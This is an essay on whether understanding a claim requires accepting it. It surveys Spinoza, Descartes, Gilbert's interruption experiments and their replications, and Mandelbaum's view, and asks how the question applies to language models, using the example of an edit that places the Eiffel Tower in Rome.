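# Does a Language Model Have to Accept a Claim in Order to Understand It?

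## What it means to understand, represent and accept a claim

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether a person can understand a claim, such as the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, without at least briefly believing it. On the acceptance-first view, which goes back to Spinoza and which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived in the 1990s, understanding a claim includes accepting it, and rejecting it is a separate, later act. On the understanding-first view, usually traced to Descartes, a person first understands the claim and then accepts it, rejects it or leaves it open. A third account attributes mistaken beliefs to memory, because people remember a claim but forget where it came from. The debate was about human minds until recently, but it now also concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in huge numbers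 of claims, many of them false.

A person can do several things with the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. She can parse it, which means knowing which tower and which city the words refer to and not confusing the sentence with "Rome is in the Eiffel Tower". She can draw its consequences. If the tower is in Rome, then it is in Italy, and a tourist who looks for it in Paris won't find it. She can attribute the claim to someone else. If her nephew believes it, she can predict that he will look for the tower on a map of Rome. She can also act on the claim by booking a flight to Rome to go up the tower.

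From the outside, at least, most people seem able to parse the claim, reason from it and attribute it to a nephew without feeling any urge to book the flight. A defender of the acceptance-first view will reply that these people did accept the claim for an instant, but stopped accepting it too quickly to notice.

### Representing, accepting, asserting

To represent a claim is to hold its content in a usable form, without taking a stand on whether it is true. Parsing a claim, supposing it and attributing it to someone all require representing it. To accept a claim (or endorse it, used here as a synonym) is to treat it as true in answering, reasoning and acting.

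A system can hold very different attitudes toward the same content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. The system might also merely suppose a war for the sake of an "if ... then" argument. An observer who knows only that the system represents a war can't predict much. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from other attitudes by its standard of correctness, which is truth. Imagining doesn't have that standard, so picturing the Eiffel Tower next to the Colosseum is not a mistake, though believing it stands there is.

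Representing a claim and accepting it are easiest to confuse in reasoning, because both support inference. Someone who merely supposes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome concludes that if it is there, Paris has lost its best-known landmark, whereas someone who accepts the claim concludes that Paris has lost it and uses that conclusion in the rest of her thinking. Single actions can also mislead, since an aunt who doesn't accept the claim might buy her nephew a guidebook to Rome just to humour him. A pattern of answers, inferences and choices across situations where nothing signals pretence is better evidence of acceptance.

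Asserting a claim, which means putting it forward in words as true, is different from accepting it. People who lie assert claims they don't accept. People can also accept a claim without ever asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. A language model that writes a story about a Roman Eiffel Tower will produce the false sentence that the tower is in Rome, but that output alone doesn't show what the model would tell a traveller who asked where the tower is. The difference between asserting and accepting is easy to overlook in a language model, because producing text is most of what the model visibly does.

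Philosophers also use "acceptance" in a narrower sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a more or less voluntary decision to stop inquiring and proceed as though the matter were settled. A scientist can accept a theory in this sense as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. The wider sense requires no decision, so a person whose travel plans run through Rome has accepted the claim even if she never made up her mind about it.

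Confidence in a claim also comes in degrees, which philosophers describe with a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) called a credence. Suppose a reader's credence in the claim about the Roman tower rises from 0.001 to 0.05 after she reads it. She still hasn't accepted the claim, and a study that records only "believes" or "doesn't believe" will miss the change in her confidence.

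### Three strengths of the thesis

The statement that understanding a claim brings acceptance with it can mean at least three things:

1. The logical thesis: acceptance is part of what understanding is, so nothing could understand a claim without accepting it.
2. The default thesis: understanding a claim automatically produces acceptance, which stays in place unless some further process prevents or removes it.
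3. The after-effect thesis: understanding itself is neutral, but people who have understood a claim often come to accept it afterwards, perhaps because they hear it again or forget who told them.

The logical thesis is the easiest to refute, since it fails if any mind or machine understands a single claim without accepting it. To understand "the Eiffel Tower is not in Rome", a listener has to understand the claim it denies, but a listener who trusts the speaker seems to accept only the denial. People also seem to understand the claims in questions and "if" clauses without accepting them. A defender of the thesis can reply that people briefly accept the claim even in these cases. That may be right, but showing it would take evidence about timing, and evidence about how certain minds happen to work wouldn't show that understanding without acceptance is impossible.

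The default thesis is about mechanism, so it allows exceptions. According to the Spinozan theory, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe it in *Belief*, acceptance is automatic and effortless and can happen even when a person is not attending to the claim, while rejection is optional and uses up attention and working memory. The thesis can be tested, because if it is true, anything that drains attention should interfere with rejecting claims far more than with accepting them.

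A follower of Descartes can agree with all of the after-effect thesis. If an experimenter shows that people who read a false claim on Monday tend to believe it by Friday, those people could still have been completely neutral about it on Monday. To support the default thesis, the experimenter has to detect acceptance soon after people read the claim.

Defenders of the default thesis usually call the initial acceptance "provisional". The idea predates both Gilbert and Spinoza. Freschi (2015), in *Can one understand a sentence without believing its content*, describes a parallel disagreement between two schools of classical Indian philosophy. For Mīmāṃsā philosophers, understanding a sentence by default includes believing that it states something true, and the hearer withdraws that belief if given a reason to. Nyāya philosophers held that a cognition needs outside validation, which for testimony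 typically means the reliability of the speaker. This should allow a hearer to understand a sentence before accepting it, although Freschi notes that an explicit theory of such understanding seems to appear only in the later, "new" Nyāya.

"Provisional" here means open to withdrawal, and a provisional acceptance could be at full strength even if it lasts only half a second. It differs from a supposition, which lapses when the exercise ends, because it keeps shaping answers and choices until something removes it.

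The qualification makes the thesis more believable, since people do not believe every falsehood they have ever read, but it also makes the thesis harder to test. If the acceptance can be arbitrarily brief, no amount of observed disbelief counts against the thesis. A defender therefore has to say what the acceptance does while it lasts, for instance that it would persist after an interruption or bias a judgment made at that moment.

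### How a language model meets a claim

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection. It operates on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes its basic task as taking a sequence of tokens and computing a probability for every token that could come next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model gives a high probability to "Paris". To write a longer text, the model adds a likely token to the sequence and repeats the process with the extended sequence.

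A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights are lasting, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model's predictions fit the training text better. Most of this happens in pretraining, on text that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on human rankings of its answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing text. The activations are temporary values that the network's units take on as it processes a particular text, and a different text produces different activations.

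Researchers also look for representations in activations. By the standard that Millière and Buckner describe, a pattern of activation represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses the information in producing its output. A model could meet this standard without accepting the claim it represents. For example, it could use the content "the tower is in Rome" to keep a piece of fiction consistent, or to explain a confused tourist's mistake.

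A claim can reach a model through the prompt or through the training text. A claim in the prompt, the text that the model reads while answering, affects the activations but doesn't change the weights. Its influence ends with the conversation unless someone puts the text into a later prompt. A claim in the training text changes the weights slightly, and that change is present in every later conversation. Chalmers maps an old distinction about human belief onto activations and weights: judgments that are active at a given moment would lie in the activations, and standing beliefs, which a person keeps even while asleep, would lie in the weights.

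When a person reads in a newspaper that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, reading the sentence may also leave a trace in her memory. An experimenter can question her a second or a week later, but can't reliably prevent that trace from forming. With a language model, an engineer can easily prevent it by freezing the weights. The model can then process the sentence a million times without any lasting change.

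The single question about humans becomes two questions for a language model. The first is whether a model that reads a false claim in its prompt treats the claim as true for the rest of that conversation. The second is whether a model trained on text that contains the claim treats it as true in later conversations where nobody has mentioned it. The answers could differ, since a model might accept false claims from its training text but not from its prompt, or the reverse.

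Training a model on a sentence makes it more likely to produce that sentence, but the model need not accept the sentence to predict it. It can predict a false sentence well by learning what sort of document contains it, much as the aunt predicts her nephew. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, in which someone notes that pretraining rewards next-token prediction and concludes that predicting tokens is all a model does. The training objective doesn't determine whether the model learns a fact about the tower or a fact about what some people write, so only tests on the trained model can show which it learned.

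### What "belief" commits one to

There are two main kinds of account of what a belief is. On a representational account, a person believes that the tower is in Rome because her mind stores a representation with that content. Philosophers sometimes say that the representation is in her "belief box". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the representation must not only be stored but also play a belief-like role, which includes being available for relevant inferences and for deliberation about how to get what one wants.

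A dispositional account explains belief mainly by patterns of behaviour and treats the inner machinery as secondary. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version: to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with one's other beliefs, were true. On this account, an alien who files tax returns and follows football like everyone else would have beliefs about tax and football, whatever was inside its head. The well-known difficulty is that behaviour depends on everything else a person thinks and wants. For example, someone who believes it is raining won't take an umbrella for that reason if she likes getting wet.

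An early experiment on the Eiffel Tower shows how the accounts apply to a language model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) calculated a small change to the weights in one layer of GPT-J so that it would place the tower in Rome. They did this without a prompt or ordinary training. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. When they gave the edited model the opening "You can get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by...", it continued with a train journey to Rome. Given another opening, it put the tower across from the Vatican.

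Meng and colleagues devised checks to distinguish knowing a fact from reciting words, and these checks are close to tests of acceptance. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should complete a paraphrase such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" with "Rome". It should still place the Louvre in Paris, since otherwise the edit may just have made the model more likely to output "Rome" in general. It should also get implied consequences right, such as where to eat lunch near the tower.

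The edit was fragile. Chalmers notes that the opening "Rome has a tower called" did not get the model to mention the Eiffel Tower, and *But is it really in Rome*, a post on LessWrong, likewise points out that the edited model writes as if the tower were in Rome only under certain wordings of the prompt. On a representational account, the edit stored something narrower than the full claim, perhaps an association that only the tower's name triggers. On a dispositional account, the model has only part of the pattern that makes up the belief. Under either account, a researcher would vary the wording, ask about consequences, and check whether the claim still guides the output.

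This is also why we can ask the question about models before settling whether they have minds. Some dispositional accounts include dispositions to feel something, such as surprise when the claim proves false, and on those accounts consciousness matters. But *AI Wellbeing* also describes a narrow version that leaves feelings out. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. His simplest example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly describes AI systems as having beliefs without ascribing mind or consciousness to them.

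Millière and Buckner report a sceptical view that ascribing beliefs to language models is a category error, as well as a more cautious position from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations, but they think it debatable whether these are beliefs, partly because the models' answers shift with the prompt. This instability makes it hard to say what a model accepts, though researchers can measure it. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it stably gives the same wrong answer, and that it seems to make different judgments at different times if its answer changes with the prompt.

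The results would have less clear implications for people. Chalmers allows that principles of human psychology may not hold for AI. A model that represented the claim about the Roman tower without accepting it would count against the logical thesis, at least for those who grant that the model understands the sentence. But it would not settle whether people accept what they read by default.

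## The view that understanding a claim includes accepting it

In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes argued that judgment involves two faculties. The intellect only presents ideas, and the will affirms them, denies them or does neither. People make mistakes because the will has a wider range than the intellect and affirms things that the intellect has not yet made clear. They can avoid such mistakes by withholding assent, and Descartes thought it obvious that everyone can do this.

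Spinoza denied that intellect and will are separate faculties. Proposition 49 in Part II of his *Ethics* (1677) states that the mind affirms and denies only what an idea involves by being an idea. His proof uses the example of affirming that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Nobody can affirm this without having the idea of a triangle. Spinoza argues that nobody can have the idea without affirming this either, because the affirmation is essential to the idea. He concludes that the idea and the affirmation are one thing, and since he picked the example at random, he applies this conclusion to every idea.

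The proof is hard to extend beyond geometry, since being in Rome is no part of what the Eiffel Tower is. Spinoza's discussion after the proof is more persuasive. He writes that to imagine a winged horse is to affirm that the horse has wings. Someone with nothing else in her mind would regard the horse as present, because she would have no reason to doubt it. Adults disbelieve in winged horses because their other ideas rule the horse out, or because they notice that their idea of it is inadequate. For Spinoza, suspending judgment is just noticing this inadequacy, so it needs no free act of will.

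Spinoza's argument is about what an idea is, and if it worked, it would establish the logical thesis that nothing can understand a claim without accepting it. The argument has little to do with when belief occurs. A reader who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris already has an idea that rules out its being in Rome when she reads a sentence that places it there. On Spinoza's account, that idea might be enough to stop her from ever believing the sentence. It was Gilbert who proposed that she believes it first and rejects it a moment later.

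### Gilbert's two stages

In *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991), Gilbert recast the dispute as one about the order of mental operations. A person must both represent a claim and assess it. On the understanding-first view, the person doesn't mark the claim as true or false until they assess it. On Gilbert's view, they already store it as true when they represent it, and assessing it changes that only if they find it false and have to "unaccept" it.

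Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, explain the difference with a library that holds a few novels and many works of nonfiction. One librarian tags every novel red and every other book blue. Another saves labour by tagging only the novels. As long as they keep up with their work, both give visitors the same answers. Then somebody shelves a new novel before either librarian can look at it, and a visitor asks what kind of book it is. The book has no tag, so the librarian who uses two colours answers that she doesn't know yet, while the one who tags only novels answers that it is nonfiction.

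Interruption can therefore distinguish two views that ordinary observation can't. If people mark claims as true or false in a single process, interrupting them should cause about as many errors on true claims as on false ones. If Gilbert is right, it should make them mistake false claims for true ones, but not the reverse.

Gilbert expects the one-sided pattern because of how perception works. A driver who sees a dachshund lying in the road swerves without first considering whether the dog is real. A driver in the desert sees oil on the road and only then recognises it as a mirage. An animal that checked everything it saw before relying on it probably wouldn't survive long. If the ability to understand statements evolved from the ability to perceive, as Gilbert and his co-authors suggest, then hearing "There's a charging rhinoceros!" might work much like seeing one. Believing statements before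 checking them also does little harm as long as most of what people hear is true.

One of Gilbert and colleagues' own examples weakens their analogy with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They cite it as a case where people must consciously reject something they couldn't help accepting. But the lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and no longer believes they are. If she were asked to cut a strip of paper to match each line, she would cut two equal strips. Her visual system still represents a difference that she no longer accepts, so even in perception, a person can represent something without accepting it. The analogy supports the milder idea that people accept what they see unless they have a reason not to.

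### Hopi nouns, smiling men and glarks

The 1990 paper reports three experiments with students at the University of Texas. In the first, 35 women saw 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" and thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. The experimenters had invented the words, so nobody could judge the statements from prior knowledge. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After a pause of two or ten seconds, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared, but some statements received no label.

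Twelve of the labelled statements counted towards the results. For four of them, two true and two false, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the label appeared, and the participant had to press a button as quickly as possible. At the end, she answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen". The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the "true" and "false" answers.

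| Label on the statement | Tone | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True | Yes | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False | No | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False | Yes | 33% | 35% | 32% |

The tone barely affected answers about true statements. For false statements, correct answers fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that participants called true rose from 21% to 33%. Gilbert predicted this one-sided pattern, but it rests on few observations. The tone's effect on correct answers differed significantly between true and false statements (p = .028), but the rise in false statements called true fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .067). Each participant saw only two false statements with a tone, which left 66 answers after the experimenters dropped two participants. The rise from 21% to 33% therefore amounts to about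 eight extra mistakes.

Participants who had forgotten a statement don't seem to have defaulted to guessing "true". To check for this, the experimenters included nine new statements in the final test. Participants wrongly called 8% of these false and only 3% true, so if anything they tended to guess "false". They also answered no more slowly about statements that the tone had interrupted, which Gilbert and colleagues took as a sign that they weren't unsure.

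The second experiment tested another possibility, that people might treat statements as true because most statements are, and might drop the habit when they expect falsehoods. Twenty women watched videos of 16 smiling men, some supposedly happy and others supposedly sad and faking it. The label "true" or "false" appeared either before or after each face, and a tone again interrupted some trials. The tone cut correct answers about the fakers from 65% to 35% but left correct answers about the sincere men roughly unchanged (60% without it, 65% with it). Seeing the label first made no detectable difference. The experimenters concluded from this that people can't easily switch to storing information as false.

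With the tone, participants judged 65% of the fakers and 65% of the sincere men to be sincere, so the labels no longer made any difference. Stored acceptance would produce these numbers, but so would a forgotten label combined with a tendency, at the time of the test, to assume that a smile was sincere. Two people rated the smiles for sincerity, and the ratings came out slightly below the middle of the scale, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. The finding about advance warning is weaker because it depends on 18 women, each of whom saw one interrupted faker with the label before the face and one with the label after it. With so little data, the experimenters could easily have missed a real benefit from the warning.

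The third experiment involved no interruption. Thirty students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, for instance that it has white fur. They then saw a series of true and false statements about glarks, and had either to judge each one or just read it as fast as possible. Some statements appeared first to be read and then, about ten seconds later, to be judged. Reading a statement first raised the share of correct judgments from 91.6% to 95.9% if it was true, but lowered it from 83.1% to 75.5% if it was false. When students judged a false statement twice, however, they were more accurate the second time.

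Gilbert and colleagues infer that reading "Glarks have brown fur" without assessing it creates a representation of the claim as true, which then competes with what the student has learned. That inference is reasonable, but the sentence may just have seemed familiar ten seconds later, and a student who had already judged it could remember her verdict. If so, the result supports only the after-effect thesis.

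### Sentences for two criminals

Mistakes in a vocabulary quiz are weak evidence that someone accepted a claim, so Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, looked at decisions. Participants played trial judges and read reports of two crimes as the text moved across a screen. The experimenters told them that statements in black were true and those in red were false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Half the participants also had to watch a row of moving digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years.

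*Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2014) gives the averages in round numbers. Undistracted participants recommended 6 years in prison when the false statements were mitigating and 7 when they were aggravating, not a significant difference. Distracted participants recommended 5 and 11 years, respectively. The false statements also affected their views of how dangerous and likeable the criminals were, and of how much counselling would help. Another experiment replaced distraction with time pressure and asked participants how much they liked a college student. Hurried readers also relied on information that the experimenters had marked as false.

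This is closer to acceptance than anything in the 1990 experiments. The red statements never mentioned a number of years, so participants had to draw conclusions from them to choose a prison sentence. Mandelbaum relies heavily on this, because being used as a premise in reasoning is one of the main things that distinguishes a belief from a string of remembered words.

*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) points out a flaw in this design. The digits distracted participants only while they were reading false statements. Distracted participants remembered the true statements as well as everyone else did, but they had read those statements without the digits, so the result can't show that accepting a true statement takes no attention.

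Pantazi and her co-authors also repeated the experiment in French with recorded voices. One speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones, and the 74 participants knew which was which. Half of them had to count every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have") while listening to both kinds of statement. In both groups, the false statements swayed judgments of the criminals by similar amounts (effect sizes of 0.48 with the counting task and 0.57 without it). The researchers calculated that 12 participants would have been enough to detect an effect of distraction as large as the original one. A second, written version followed the 1993 experiment much more closely, and distraction again made no difference.

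This partly supports Gilbert, since people are even worse at ignoring labelled falsehoods than his results suggested. But his argument that rejecting a claim is a separate, effortful act depended on distraction making people worse at it. If attentive listeners are swayed just as much, Pantazi and colleagues have confirmed the bias but removed part of the reason to accept Gilbert's explanation of it.

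### From errors to acceptance

The experimenters observed the answers and prison sentences that participants gave after reading. They inferred from those later responses that a participant accepted the claim at the moment she understood it, and the timing of the Hopi experiment makes this a large inference. She saw the statement about the twyrin for eight seconds, then waited at least two more before the label appeared. The tone came after the label, so it interrupted her handling of the word "false" long after she had understood the statement. Nobody measured what she thought of the statement in the meantime.

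Suppose that she kept an open mind when she read the statement, and the tone then stopped her from connecting "false" with it. When asked about it later, she remembered it from what she took to be a vocabulary lesson and guessed that it was probably true. She would have made the same mistake without first accepting the statement. The check with unfamiliar statements doesn't rule this out, because a person may well guess "false" about a word she has never seen and "true" about one she remembers studying. Explanations like this, in which a person remembers the statement but not its label, belong to the memory account.

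The experiment could have provided a better test, because six of the statements in the main part of the session had no label, just like the untagged book in the library. Participants should call such statements true if the acceptance-first view is right, and press "no information" if the understanding-first view is right. But the final test included only the twelve labelled statements and the nine unfamiliar ones, so "no information" was never the right answer.

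The table also fits the library analogy less well than the headline result does. If the tone had left false statements untagged, participants should have called them true about as often as they called true statements true. They called false statements true 33% of the time and true statements true 58% of the time. A defender can plausibly reply that the tone came too late to prevent every rejection. But correct answers about false statements fell by 20 points, and only 12 of those points went to "true". The other 8 went to answers such as "no information", as a follower of Descartes would expect.

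The 1990 results fairly directly support the conclusion that a person's record of a claim as false is easier to disrupt than her record of a claim as true. A single process that marks claims as true or false with equal ease would not produce this asymmetry, so anyone who holds the simplest understanding-first view needs a further explanation, such as that people guessed during the test or that the word "false" is harder to remember.

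### Mandelbaum's case

Mandelbaum argues that if the acceptance-first view explains a wide range of psychological findings that otherwise look unrelated, it deserves to be taken seriously even if no single experiment proves it. His version is stricter than Gilbert's. He holds that any thought that could be true or false produces a belief as soon as it occurs, whether it comes from reading, seeing or imagining. In his view, human minds are built this way, so nobody can prevent it.

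His main evidence is the perseverance of discredited beliefs. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave participants 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real note from each pair. The experimenters told some participants that they had done very well (24 out of 25, for instance) and others that they had done badly, then admitted to fixing the scores in advance. Participants who had received high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and those who had received low scores still thought they were worse.

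Mandelbaum concedes that this result alone shows only that beliefs are hard to get rid of, because the participants had every reason to believe the scores when they received them. He relies instead on a version by Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff, who warned participants before the task that the scores would be bogus. The scores still affected how participants rated themselves. Mandelbaum argues that if people could understand a score without accepting it, they would have done so here. The result also counts against the suggestion that people merely follow a rule of thumb to believe what they are told, because they can usually drop a rule of thumb once they know it doesn't apply.

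The version with the warning is the best evidence in his paper, because the warning removes any good reason to accept the score in the first place. But the result has another possible explanation. A participant who sees a high score may think of reasons she would be good at the task, perhaps that she reads a lot of letters at work. She remembers those reasons when she rates herself, and they don't depend on the score being genuine. The score would then have changed her opinion of herself without her accepting that she got 24 pairs right.

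Much the same goes for his other exhibits:

- People asked whether they are happy with their social lives tend to find that they are, and people asked whether they are unhappy tend to find that too. Mandelbaum's explanation is that they believe whichever possibility the question raises and then look for evidence in its favour.
- An absurd number can influence a later estimate. People first asked whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9 guess on average that he died at 50, and people first asked about 140 guess 67. (He was 78.) Mandelbaum holds that they briefly believe the absurd number to be the answer.
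- Negation takes time. Just after reading "Surgeons aren't butchers", people are quick to recognise the word "clumsy", as if they had read that surgeons are butchers. The negation takes effect between half a second and a second later.
- People say "yes" more often on personality questionnaires when they also have to pick out the piano notes in background music.

A claim can have all of these effects without anyone accepting it. To understand "Surgeons aren't butchers", a reader has to represent surgeons as butchers, and that may be enough to bring "clumsy" to mind. A question about unhappiness can remind someone of a lonely weekend. Belief seems an especially odd explanation in the Gandhi example, since people who thought he died at 9 would hardly guess 50. Mandelbaum's list is good evidence that representing a claim almost always has effects, but it is evidence of acceptance only if nothing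 short of acceptance could produce them.

The obvious objection is that people can think of the claim that dogs are made of paper and be quite sure they don't believe it. Mandelbaum replies that people can't observe their own beliefs directly. They notice only their conscious judgments, and they judge almost at once that dogs are not made of paper. On his theory, they still believe that dogs are made of paper, but much more weakly than they believe the opposite. He holds that such contradictory beliefs are common, and that further thought only changes how strong each one is.

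Mandelbaum illustrates this with Fred, a thin man in his thirties who thinks he sees a beer gut whenever he looks down. His friends assure him that he doesn't have one. Fred trusts them and says so, but he goes on buying baggy shirts and hesitating over fried chicken. On Mandelbaum's theory, Fred believes both that he has a beer gut and that he doesn't. The theory holds that the first belief is stronger because he looks down every day but hears from his friends only occasionally.

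Fred is a convincing case of someone who accepts a claim he denies, because the claim guides so much of what he does. The belief about paper dogs is different, because Mandelbaum admits that it would produce hardly any behaviour. Even with a more sensible claim, that all dogs carry deadly viruses, he expects at most that a person who had just considered it would sweat slightly near a dog. That reaction falls well short of accepting the claim. It also falls short of Mandelbaum's own standard, since he says that considering a claim raises credence in it roughly to the point where it would generally affect behaviour.

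A belief that is too weak to show up in behaviour and invisible to the person who has it is very hard to test for. But Mandelbaum's theory can be tested against cases of brain damage. If acceptance is automatic and rejection is a separate ability, damage might destroy the ability to reject claims but spare acceptance, and he cites patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who appear to fit that description. Finding patients with the opposite problem, who still understand what they hear but can no longer believe it, could refute the theory.

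## The view that acceptance is a separate step

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) explains that, for Descartes, the intellect presents the will with a complete content for judgment. On this view, a person who reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome understands the whole claim before she takes any stand on it, and if she later agrees, she agrees with the same claim she understood.

The will's assent isn't always a free choice. In the *Fourth Meditation*, Descartes reports that he could not help judging that he existed, because a great inclination of his will followed the great light in his intellect. He felt no such inclination about whether his mind was distinct from his body. He was supposing that he had no persuasive reason on either side yet, so he could affirm the distinction, deny it or make no judgment. Someone can also hold that understanding comes before belief while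 agreeing with Hume, who, according to the same encyclopedia, denied that belief is subject to the will at all.

Psychologists test a more specific version of this view, which Mandelbaum breaks into three parts: people can entertain a claim before they accept it, they accept and reject claims by the same mental process, and both accepting and rejecting take effort. Only the first part is essential. Gilbert's results count against the idea that accepting and rejecting take equal effort, but a person could find accepting much easier and still do neither until she has understood the claim.

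### Claims inside other claims

The main philosophical argument for the view is about sentences that contain a claim without asserting it. Suppose someone reasons, "If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy. The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Therefore, it is in Italy." Her reasoning is valid only if "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" expresses the same claim in the first two sentences. Yet many people accept the first sentence while being certain that the tower is not in Rome. They could not do this if understanding a claim included affirming it, because they would have to affirm that the tower is in Rome just to understand the sentence. The philosopher Peter Geach used the term "the Frege point", after the logician Gottlob Frege, for the principle that a claim remains the same whether or not it is asserted.

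Denials raise the same problem, and so do reports such as "her nephew thinks that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which people often use to describe a belief they don't share. "The tower is in Rome or in Paris" is an even harder case, because a reader who accepted both halves would believe that the tower is in two cities.

Someone who holds that acceptance comes first can grant all of this and still deny that it bears on the order of mental events. The Frege point is about what a sentence commits its speaker to. Accepting an "if" sentence doesn't logically require accepting its first half, but a mind might still accept the first half briefly while processing the sentence, just as someone adding 19 and 6 may get to 20 first, though the sum doesn't require that step.

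Mandelbaum holds that people can reject only complete claims, so they have to put together the affirmative claim, and thereby accept it, before they can process a "not". In "John believes that Jesse is not a communist", he expects a reader to process "Jesse is a communist" first, then the negation, and then the rest of the sentence. Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, states that under the theory, a person who takes any attitude to a claim, such as imagining it, doubting it or hoping for it, has to entertain it and therefore believes it.

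This reply requires giving up Spinoza's view that an idea and its affirmation are the same thing. In Mandelbaum's account, a reader first accepts a claim and then rejects it, so the claim must stay the same while her attitude to it changes. This is Descartes's distinction between a content and an attitude towards it. The remaining dispute is whether the first attitude is always acceptance, and no argument from grammar can settle that.

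### Rejecting a claim without trying

Gilbert's participants knew nothing about twyrins, but most people who read that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome already know that it is in Paris. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) therefore repeated Gilbert's procedure with ordinary statements in German. People had firm views about some of them ("Perfume contains scents", "Soft soap is edible") and could do little more than guess about others ("Krypton is a noble gas", "Toothpaste contains sulfur"). The 36 participants, all psychology students, studied 96 statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On half the trials, a tone started when the word appeared and continued until they pressed a key.

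When people could only guess whether the statements were true, the result looked like Gilbert's. The tone cut correct answers about false statements from 55% to 45% and made no difference to true ones. When people had firm views, correct answers about false statements fell from 83% to 79%. That drop just missed statistical significance, so distraction may still have reduced accuracy a little, but its effect on false statements did not differ reliably from its effect on true ones.

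A student might have believed "Soft soap is edible" while studying it and consulted what she knew about soap only when the question came up. To guard against this, Richter and colleagues limited the time for answering, sometimes to 1.4 seconds, and added 48 questions about statements the students had not studied. Shorter limits made answers about the new statements much less accurate, even when students had firm views about them. Accuracy fell much less when students had studied a statement and had a firm view about it, which suggests that they had already judged whether it was true on first reading. However, the experimenters had labelled which of the studied statements were true, and those labels could have helped the students answer.

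A second experiment, with 38 students, left out the labels and used only statements about which people had firm views. This time the tone made no difference (82% correct with it and without it). It also made no detectable difference whether the students were trying to remember which statements were true or only the sentences themselves. Students correctly rejected 65% of the false statements they had never seen, but 78% or 79% of those they had read earlier. This is the opposite of Gilbert's result with glarks, where an earlier reading made people worse at rejecting a false statement. Faster reading probably explains part of the improvement, because only answers within the time limit counted and a familiar sentence is quicker to read. Scores for true statements rose only three points after an earlier reading, though they had less room to improve.

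To detect people rejecting a claim as they read it, Richter and colleagues adapted the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" if the ink is blue, because they can't help reading the word. Their participants watched three-word sentences appear one word at a time and had to judge the spelling of one word. The correct response did not depend on whether the sentence was true. In the last of these experiments, 37 native speakers of German saw each word for 300 or 600 milliseconds. The table gives their average response times for the final word.

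| Sentence | Correct spelling (answer "yes") | Misspelling (answer "no") |
|---|---|---|
| True | 697 ms | 758 ms |
| False | 912 ms | 790 ms |

People were slow to say "yes" to a correct spelling when the word completed a false sentence, and slow to say "no" to a misspelling when the word completed a true one. They seem to have already begun to say "no" to the false sentence, although nobody had asked them whether it was true. Word association is an unlikely explanation, because the subject and the final word were about equally related in the true and false sentences.

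Richter and colleagues cite other signs that people unintentionally check what they read. After reading that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and the fire grew hotter, people answer whether water extinguishes fire more quickly than they do after a control text. Suspicion also changes what comes to mind. When people have just seen a face they have learned to distrust, a word like "hollow" speeds up their response to "full" more than a synonym of "full" does.

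In *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, a critique of the acceptance-first view, Peters (2017) argues that the spelling results don't fit the idea that rejection takes effort. The participants were only checking the sentences for spelling and had no reason to make an effort to reject them, so Peters concludes that they must have rejected them automatically.

I think Peters is right about effort, but his argument doesn't settle which comes first.

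Participants took between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds to answer, which is enough time to accept a sentence and then reject it, if both steps are quick and rejection is well practised. They also took about 120 milliseconds longer overall when the sentence was false. We would expect this delay if rejection is an extra step, as the acceptance-first view holds, but odd sentences may simply be harder to take in.

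Richter and colleagues conclude that Gilbert's model still holds where people have little knowledge to draw on, as when they read medical information or hear about events they did not witness. They also say they can't tell from their data whether checking starts only after understanding has finished.

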